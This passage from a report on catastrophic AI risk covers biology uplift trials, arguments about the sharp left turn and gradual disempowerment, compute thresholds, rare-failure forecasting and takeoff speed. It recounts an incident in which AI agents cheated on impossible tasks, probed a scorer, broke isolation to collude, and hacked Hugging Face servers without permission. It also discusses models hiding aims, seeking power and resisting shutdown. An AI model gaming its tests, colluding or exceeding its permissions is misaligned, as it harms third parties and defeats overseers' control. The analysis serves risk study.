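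According to the laboratory notebooks, many people ordered both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method. The 12 who finished were 41 percent of those who had a chance, compared with the 21 percent suggested by the original figures. Some of the others might have failed even with the right pieces and method, and people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

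The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before it ended. The result is good evidence that high test scores exaggerated the practical help available then. It is weak evidence about late 2026, because better advice could remove one of the obstacles even if users' manual skills did not improve. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection said its own laboratory trials were in their early stages. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), beginners only had to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and experts graded the plans.

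More uplift in the laboratory would not raise the risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. One simple explanation is that a quarter of the risk comes from people whose chances of causing an outbreak would rise fivefold, while the rest, which could include laboratory accidents and experts who don't need the help, would stay the same.

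### Known weapons and novel ones

In 2026 Anthropic distinguished between models that help people make known biological or chemical weapons and models that help them make novel ones. The trial is relevant only to known weapons, since every task followed an established procedure. For these weapons, the model mostly teaches people what is already known, and some defences already exist. DNA sellers can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, and there may be a vaccine.

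To help create a novel weapon, the model would have to contribute to research that nobody has done. The people best placed to use such help are experts with money and a laboratory, who already have the skills that the trial's beginners lacked. The possible harm is greater because a new pathogen might not be on any list of dangerous pathogens and might evade existing vaccines. But designing a new pathogen adds stages that can fail. A design that looks deadly on a computer may not survive in a living host, and finding out takes experiments.

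Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes for METR that studies of expert teams would be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than students and it's difficult to define success in research that has no known answer. Even the trial with beginners took four people over a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. As a result, we know least about how much AI helps expert teams, where its help could do the most harm. People with some university training, who fall between beginners and experts, could also gain more than beginners because they ask better questions and notice more errors, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

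### The sharp left turn

Each condition that must be met before a capability can cause harm gives people a chance to intervene. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a sufficiently capable AI would take all these chances away.

In 2022 Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems start to work well in fields far outside their training, including ones that let them reshape the world. He expects that their alignment, meaning their tendency to pursue what their developers intended, won't carry over to the new fields. Part of the reasoning is that a model can correct a false belief, such as one about chemistry, when its experiments fail, but getting closer to a wrong aim gives it no evidence that the aim is wrong.

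In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody will be able to correct the first critical failure. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents. This works while AI models are weak, because people can shut down a model that misbehaves and train it again. Once a model is strong enough to stop them, the method for aligning it has to work the first time, in conditions nobody could fully test.

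If they are right, the conditions for catastrophe are far from independent, because the model itself makes the attempt and its general ability lets it gain access, complete the remaining stages and defeat the defences. If four conditions each have a 10 percent chance and are independent, the chance that all four hold is 1 in 10,000. If a single cause brings about all four, the chance is 1 in 10.

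The argument depends most on the claim that capability will carry over to new fields and alignment won't. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than capability. This is partly plausible, since it's often easier to recognise what people want than to do it. An apprentice knows that the customer wants a working boiler long before he can repair one. But Soares's worry is that an AI could know what people want and still not care about it.

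The review traces the disagreement partly to how much autonomy each side expects AI to have. People who supervise a model closely can correct it as it enters a new field. But if a model works and learns alone for months, its aims could go wrong without anyone noticing. Today's models are somewhere in between, so their mostly good behaviour under supervision is only modest evidence of how more independent models would behave.

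It's also unclear whether general ability will leap suddenly. According to Mother Jones, METR concluded in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, though Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. On a similar measure, OpenAI found that its own pace had increased only slightly. Neither result shows models suddenly mastering fields far from their training, though faster research could make that happen sooner.

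Someone who expects a sharp left turn should become less confident if several generations of models made large gains in unfamiliar fields and kept behaving as intended with little supervision. Good behaviour alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that understood its situation could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Researchers would also have to examine the models' internal workings and show that they could detect hidden aims deliberately trained into a model. Sceptics should worry more if a model that had behaved well for a long time began to pursue other aims as soon as it mastered a new field, especially if further training only taught it to hide them.

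### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea that a capability can overpower society by itself. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, and a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025) makes clear that they don't mean to play down AI's effects. According to a summary by Aalborg University, they expect those effects to unfold over decades and think that existing institutions can keep people in control.

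Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is any capability threshold beyond which AI will have sudden effects, because an invention takes time to change the world. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this process into stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies build products from it, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users try the products, and eventually people change how they work. A leap in the first stage doesn't shorten the others, as the slow spread of medical AI shows.

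This delay also gives defenders time to adapt, often with the same tools as the attackers. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk, making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. In biosecurity, for example, the United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

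The biology trial partly supports them. Language models made beginners about four times as accurate at tasks on a computer and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in a laboratory, which is the sort of gap between test and practice they describe. But Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the gap to the models' errors, which a developer can fix by releasing a better model, without any institution having to change.

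Slow adoption by society as a whole is the weakest part of the case, because a catastrophe may need only one adopter. If a hundred malicious groups each take five years on average to learn to use a new capability, and their times follow an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do, the first group will be ready after 18 days on average. Among defenders, the slowest may matter most, since a hospital that hasn't updated its software is exposed even if every other hospital has.

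How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for biological weapons, because a group that wants to build one still has to learn laboratory skills. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where a model can do much of the work itself. For loss of control, the developer is the first adopter, and it may give a new model access to its own computers long before the public can use the model.

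Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters should reconsider if a small group caused severe harm within months of a model's release and investigators found that the group couldn't have done it without the model. A trial could also give them reason to reconsider before any attack. Righetti notes that the first trial established a baseline for beginners, so a later one that found, say, 15 percentage points of uplift would be easier to interpret. If beginners using an ordinary chatbot did that much better, it would show that practical help can grow quickly without slow institutional change. Critics should be reassured if several large jumps in capability passed without more severe attacks, even though attackers had access to the models and many defenders were slow to respond.

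### Gradual disempowerment

Both sides of that dispute assume that slow change is safer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through the slow adoption of AI, without any jump in capability, attack or coordinated plan by AI systems.

They start from the reasons why economies and governments serve people. Some are things people do deliberately, such as voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Others are easy to overlook because they have always been there. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to educate people and keep them healthy.

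If AI does the work more cheaply, these reasons weaken. A company that insists on human workers and managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' goodwill less. These effects also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

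Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on public payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. The early signs could be misleading. In a simplified economic model they present, wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete.

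This argument largely doesn't depend on the five premises about surprise. Developers could forecast every capability correctly and release each one on schedule, and the outcome would be the same. The threshold is also different in kind, because it concerns how little society needs people, which depends on exposure as well as capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to the loss of jobs and then of basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

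The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing work to losing power. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money while they still have the votes. In many countries, retired people keep considerable political influence although they no longer work. Norway has earned vast sums from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and is still a democracy. These cases are only partly reassuring. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers. Retired people live in societies that still need everyone else to work. No country has yet stopped needing its people both as workers and as a source of taxes and soldiers, so we can't know from history whether their rights would survive.

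The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while people were better at half of all jobs, companies and governments would still need them.

Kulveit and colleagues' view would lose support if AI took over a large share of paid work in some country while ordinary people kept their incomes and their influence over the government. Labour's share of GDP is the easiest sign to track. A fall from 60 to 40 percent would break with more than a century of stability, but by itself it would be evidence only of economic change. To support the view, researchers would also have to find that governments respond less to voters as they depend less on them for revenue. They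 could compare countries or regions that adopt AI at different speeds and check whether governments also become less responsive where AI replaces workers fastest.

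## Scale: training compute, number of copies and size of harm

When researchers talk about scaling, they usually mean the compute that trains or runs a model. Scale can also mean the number of copies and users. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people lose power because companies and governments use AI everywhere, and no single model has to be exceptionally capable. The scale of a disaster is the number of people a failure could hurt.

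Training compute, number of copies and size of harm don't always increase together. A small model that suggests the next word on a billion phones can do little damage despite its reach, while a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train might run in only one laboratory. Premise 3 is about exposure, but regulators mostly count training compute, and they can't tell from either figure how many people one failure would hurt.

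### Training compute as a proxy for danger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Unless the developer successfully contests this, it has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such thresholds as a way to pick out models that might be dangerous, so that regulators can examine them more closely.

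Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because a company can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that aviation regulators can estimate risk from past failures, but AI has no comparable record, and tests can't cover every danger. This makes thresholds particularly relevant to unexpected capabilities, since they at least apply to a model whose worst ability nobody thought to test.

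The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which leads her to expect fixed thresholds to fail. It also lists several ways around them. A developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, so a model can gain a new skill while its total compute hardly changes.

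A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved every year, an ability that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 in three years, and models below the threshold could have it soon afterwards. Regulators could raise the threshold to examine fewer models, but they would then miss more of the efficient ones.

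Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to interpret. Operations spent predicting web pages and operations spent practising how to break into software count equally towards the total. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning on security tasks. The total rises by less than 6 percent and stays below the European threshold, though the extra training might account for most of the model's hacking skill.

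*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that a model's capabilities are a better proxy for risk than its training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, largely defend compute thresholds, but they think it's a mistake to argue over which is better, because regulators can use both. They also suggest considering the number of users. Using both compute and capabilities seems right as long as nobody treats low training compute as proof of safety. A regulator can use compute to decide which developers to question first, then use tests to find out what their models can do.

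### Computation at run time

After a developer has trained a model, users decide how long it works on each task. Mythos Preview and the other models that AISI tested did better on its simulated attacks when they had more tokens to use, and AISI expects the gains to continue past its limit of 100 million tokens.

Such a run uses very little compute compared with training. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. For a model with a trillion active parameters, a run of 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the European threshold. An attacker could make the run ten times longer without adding to the model's training compute.

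*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a compute threshold could become as powerful as the models above it if it runs for longer. But the performance of a model as capable as GPT-4 might stop improving long before it used 100,000 times as much computation. Regulators could try to include run-time computation in the threshold, but then whether a model exceeded it would depend on how each customer used the model, which is much harder to check.

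Similarly, testers who stop after 10 million tokens may conclude that a model lacks an ability that it would show after 100 million.

### Rare failures over many runs

Exposure matters even if every run is short. Let p be the chance that one run causes some harmful event. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs causes the event is (1 − p)^n, so

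P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of events is np. With p at one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Number of runs | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

A developer who tests the model a thousand times will almost certainly not see the event, but will almost certainly see it after releasing the same model to the public.

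Many harmful events could therefore occur in deployment even if testing produces none. If a thousand independent runs produce no harmful events, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that p, the probability of a harmful event per run, is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, ten million runs would produce 30,000 events. Leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, so something that happens to one user in a million each week would happen about 700 times a week.

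### Forecasting from a small test

Developers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query makes the model behave in a particular harmful way. Suppose a query produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries and a refusal the rest of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably record a refusal, but can still detect the small risk from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

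Most of the risk comes from a few queries, so the researchers look only at the ten riskiest in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Using a branch of statistics that deals with extremes, such as record floods, they expect it to follow a power law:

−ln Q(n) = A · n^(−c)

where A and c are constants fitted to those ten queries. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The left side has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A developer could get this warning from a thousand queries that all produced refusals.

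Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, forecasts were that accurate 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

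They also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down across 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions, which may not show how they would behave on an open-ended task.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful to developers who already know what they are looking for. A tenfold error may not matter much if the forecast risk is one in a billion, but it would matter if the risk were near one in a million and the developer expected a million runs. The researchers also extrapolated over at most three factors of ten, while a developer going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would need to extrapolate over six. They assumed that real users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which is unlikely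 if criminals change their queries after each refusal. The developer also has to name the behaviour first, so the method can't forecast a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

### When copies fail together

Copies of a model share the same parameters, and often the same tools and instructions, so a situation that causes one copy to make a mistake may cause all of them to make it. The exposure formula does not account for this because it assumes that runs are independent.

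Suppose a company runs a thousand copies, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the company will see about one a day, and the chance that all the copies fail at once is negligible. Now suppose the copies share a flaw, and one day in a thousand something triggers it in all of them. Each copy still fails once every thousand days on average, but the company sees no failures for years and then loses all thousand copies on the same day. The formula for independent failures would overstate the chance of any failure on a given day (63 percent instead of 0.1 percent) and badly understate how bad a failure could be.

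Communication can also link failures, because one copy can pass a discovery or a bad aim to others. If each copy that joins a harmful activity brings in R others on average, a single copy leads to a group of about 2 when R is 0.5, and about 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the group can keep growing until few copies are left to recruit. So a small increase in how readily copies influence one another can turn a minor failure into a very large one.

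### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the set of tests for attacking flawed software. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

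Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR later read the agents' messages and a large sample of their reasoning, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test made no such check, and the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

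The intrusion was serious but far from a catastrophe. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials, and copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in a November talk that no critical data had been stolen (reported in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called it the most severe activity of this kind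 that the company had identified from its models.

The agents clearly did not act independently. If OpenAI had started 20,000 of them, for example, the 700 attackers would be 3.5 percent of the total. If each agent had joined independently at that rate, about 19 of the 533 already active on the message board would have taken part. METR found that over 90 percent of those 533 took part, or at least 480.

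Some of this difference comes from what the agents had in common before they exchanged any messages. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22 percent of tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. The agents using the board were therefore the ones most likely to cheat anyway.

But the messages mattered too. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join them. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because it had no permission to interfere with a real company's systems, and another told it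 to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. It is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, since the agents also hindered each other and never found a general method of fooling the scorer. Researchers would have to repeat the test with and without the board to separate the effect of the messages from that of the impossible tasks. METR couldn't do this with the model that drove the attack because it had no access to that model. METR also relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, and its data was missing some of the activity.

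The incident also suggests that training compute is an unreliable guide to danger. Two models took part, and OpenAI describes them as comparable in scale. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute went into either model or how many agents of each kind it ran. If both models used similar amounts of training compute, a compute threshold would not have distinguished between them.

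OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, long runs and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But a rare combination of events can become common if there are enough runs. In early experiments, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers use. If customers ran a hundred times as many similar tasks, that would cancel out the improvement. The risk per run may be much lower still, because most customers don't ask for anything like ExploitGym and OpenAI has other safeguards in its products.

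There is some evidence that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't an isolated incident. Hindustan Times describes a second group of OpenAI agents, which made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers, beginning in May. OpenAI said the edits were unrelated to the attack. In November, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents. These claims are untested in court, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

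### Many small harms and one large harm

A model that gives ten thousand people bad advice about a rash causes many small harms. The patients see different doctors, most recover, and the developer can learn from their complaints. A failure that cuts off a city's water is harder to recover from, even if the total harm is the same, because everyone needs help at once and the people who would normally provide it are affected too. More users will usually mean more small harms, but wider use can cause a catastrophe only if the failures are linked or one failure affects something that a great many people depend on.

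Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who read some of the wiki messages, expects the danger to come from linked failures. According to Hindustan Times, he told Reuters that the greatest threat may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI", not one superintelligent system. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, even though such a swarm attacked his company. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate, and that studying such failures doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes.

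The rate of large harms is hard to estimate from the number of small ones. For many kinds of disaster, the share of events that hurt at least x people falls roughly as x^(−k). Suppose there are 1,000 AI incidents that each hurt at least one person. If k is 1, we should expect about one of them to hurt a thousand people or more. If k is 2, we should expect only 0.001, or one in every million incidents. A few dozen minor incidents aren't enough to determine k, or whether the pattern holds at all for much larger harms. A catastrophe may also need a motive that the small incidents lacked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, and METR's investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this.

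With better incident records, we could answer part of this question. Companies would have to publish the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, because 80 incidents is a rate of one in 1,250 over 100,000 runs, but one in 125,000 over ten million. For each incident, they would also record how long the runs were, how many copies took part, whether the copies had communicated or shared a flaw, how many people were harmed, and what stopped the harm from spreading. The records should include near misses, because a company that reports only successful attacks will leave out most of the evidence.

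If the number of incidents grew in proportion to the number of runs, and each still involved few copies and little harm, exposure would be producing more small harms without making a catastrophe much more likely. It would be more worrying if incidents involved more copies as companies deployed more of them, and the harm from the worst incidents grew faster than the number of incidents. The clearest support for premise 3 would be a series of incidents in which an ability nobody had forecast spread to many systems before anyone understood it, and the harm increased with the number of systems it reached.

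## Timing: how much warning there is

Incident records help only if people have time to act on them. The fourth premise is that safeguards will come too late, because the warning time will be shorter than the response time. Suppose the first sign of a dangerous capability appears in January, and criminals could use the capability to do serious harm by September. Eight months is probably enough for a company that only has to block certain requests to its own model, but not for a health service that needs a year to replace its old computers.

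### Calculating the time left

How soon the best model will reach a harm threshold depends on the distance left and the speed of progress:

time left = (margin − jump) / pace

The margin and the jump are both measured in months of progress at the earlier pace. At a pace of 1.9, developers now make 1.9 months of that progress each calendar month. If the margin is 12 months and a jump like that of Mythos Preview uses up 7, the remaining 5 months of progress take about 2.6 calendar months.

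Warning time can be longer than this, because someone still has to use the capability after a model reaches the threshold. It can also be shorter, because it begins only when someone detects a sign. If testers take a month to notice the jump, they have 1.6 months left before the threshold instead of 2.6.

The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant. If the pace started at 1.9 and doubled every year, the five months of progress would take about 2.5 months instead of 2.6, but 24 months of progress would take 9.5 months instead of 12.6. Further acceleration therefore makes the most difference to dangers that still seem far away.

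### Smooth progress is not always slow

In writing on AI risk, a *takeoff* is AI's shift from little influence in the world to overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

A takeoff can be continuous and still fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. That is an average of about 2 percentage points a month, so no single month would look dramatic. But institutions often take years to react to a technology, so weaker versions of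 a dangerous capability help them prepare only if those versions arrive early enough.

Economic statistics may give especially little warning. As *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains, AI can improve steadily while it is still too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent of the world's output, and AI output grows tenfold every year while the rest stays constant. After two years, total output is about 10 percent higher. After three years it has doubled, and after four it is 11 times its original level.

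### What Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He also argued that an AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy normally grows.

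Yudkowsky thought a crucial advance could make AI far more capable before weaker systems had changed the economy much. He argued partly from evolution. Human brains are not so different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built rockets. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to make technology. AI developers try to make every generation of models useful, so he expected useful abilities to grow more steadily.

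Christiano and Yudkowsky even disagreed about the word "slow". Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means faster progress at first, because AI changes the world before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they may expect AI's large effects later than people who expect a fast takeoff do.

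In the 2021 exchanges, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for evidence in recent results. One came from EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky thought that this result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view for current AI. But he had trouble finding out how many frames an earlier program, MuZero, would have needed, so it was hard to say how large the jump was.

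Christiano also gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, because he also thought they would probably fail.

On the larger question, Christiano and Yudkowsky have each been partly right so far. Much as Christiano expected, weaker systems came first, several companies built them, and AI now helps with research well before it can do all of it. But world output has not come close to doubling in four years, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that the economy would give such a warning. Their disagreement isn't settled, because the superintelligence they were arguing about doesn't exist yet.

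Christiano's test may still fail. In 2021 he gave about a 30 percent chance that output would double in one year without first doubling in four. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thought by November 2026 that there was a 1 in 3 chance that, unless developers slowed down, they could within a year have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. If that happened and output then doubled in a single year, no four-year doubling would have preceded it. Less capable AI would still have come first, as Christiano predicted, but the economy would have shown it less clearly than he expected.

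Yudkowsky also predicted that governments would not prepare for future AI or coordinate competently, according to a guide to the 2021 conversations by MIRI, the institute where he works. The record is mixed at best. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that several leading companies supported a voluntary slowdown in 2026, but that Donald Trump, the US president, opposed it.

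### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The pace of 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

METR found that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the different analyses, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

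The 1.4 figure may be more useful for a threshold that any company could cross, because it is closer to the pace of the leading models in general. A company that is catching up can improve quickly without making the industry's first dangerous model arrive sooner, but its own pace matters more once it takes the lead.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace, and without AI the company would still be working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

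The company's staff reported far larger benefits, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. If programming took half of a researcher's time and became 12 times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.85 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

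The speed-up surprised METR too, according to its own text, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Its researchers had thought the pace would be hard to raise, because each advance usually takes more effort than the last and progress depends on growing compute. METR notes that it may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended.

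Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

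There are some reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Mother Jones reports that one of the assessment's co-authors received a job offer from the company during the project and turned it down.

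Unreleased models reduce the warning that outsiders get. Anthropic had earlier put its acceleration at 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, three of them finished training between July and October. Outsiders therefore learned of this progress up to four months after it happened. An investigation as long as METR's would also take almost all of the 2.6 months in the earlier example.

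These models also affect how to use the formula. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the old pace before and after it. In that case, subtracting the jump from the margin and also assuming a pace of 1.9 would count the same progress twice. He argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation because they show progress continuing at a higher rate.

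### OpenAI's smaller increase

On 18 November OpenAI published a study of its own research that found only a small increase in pace. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 1.17 times as fast. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on Epoch AI's.

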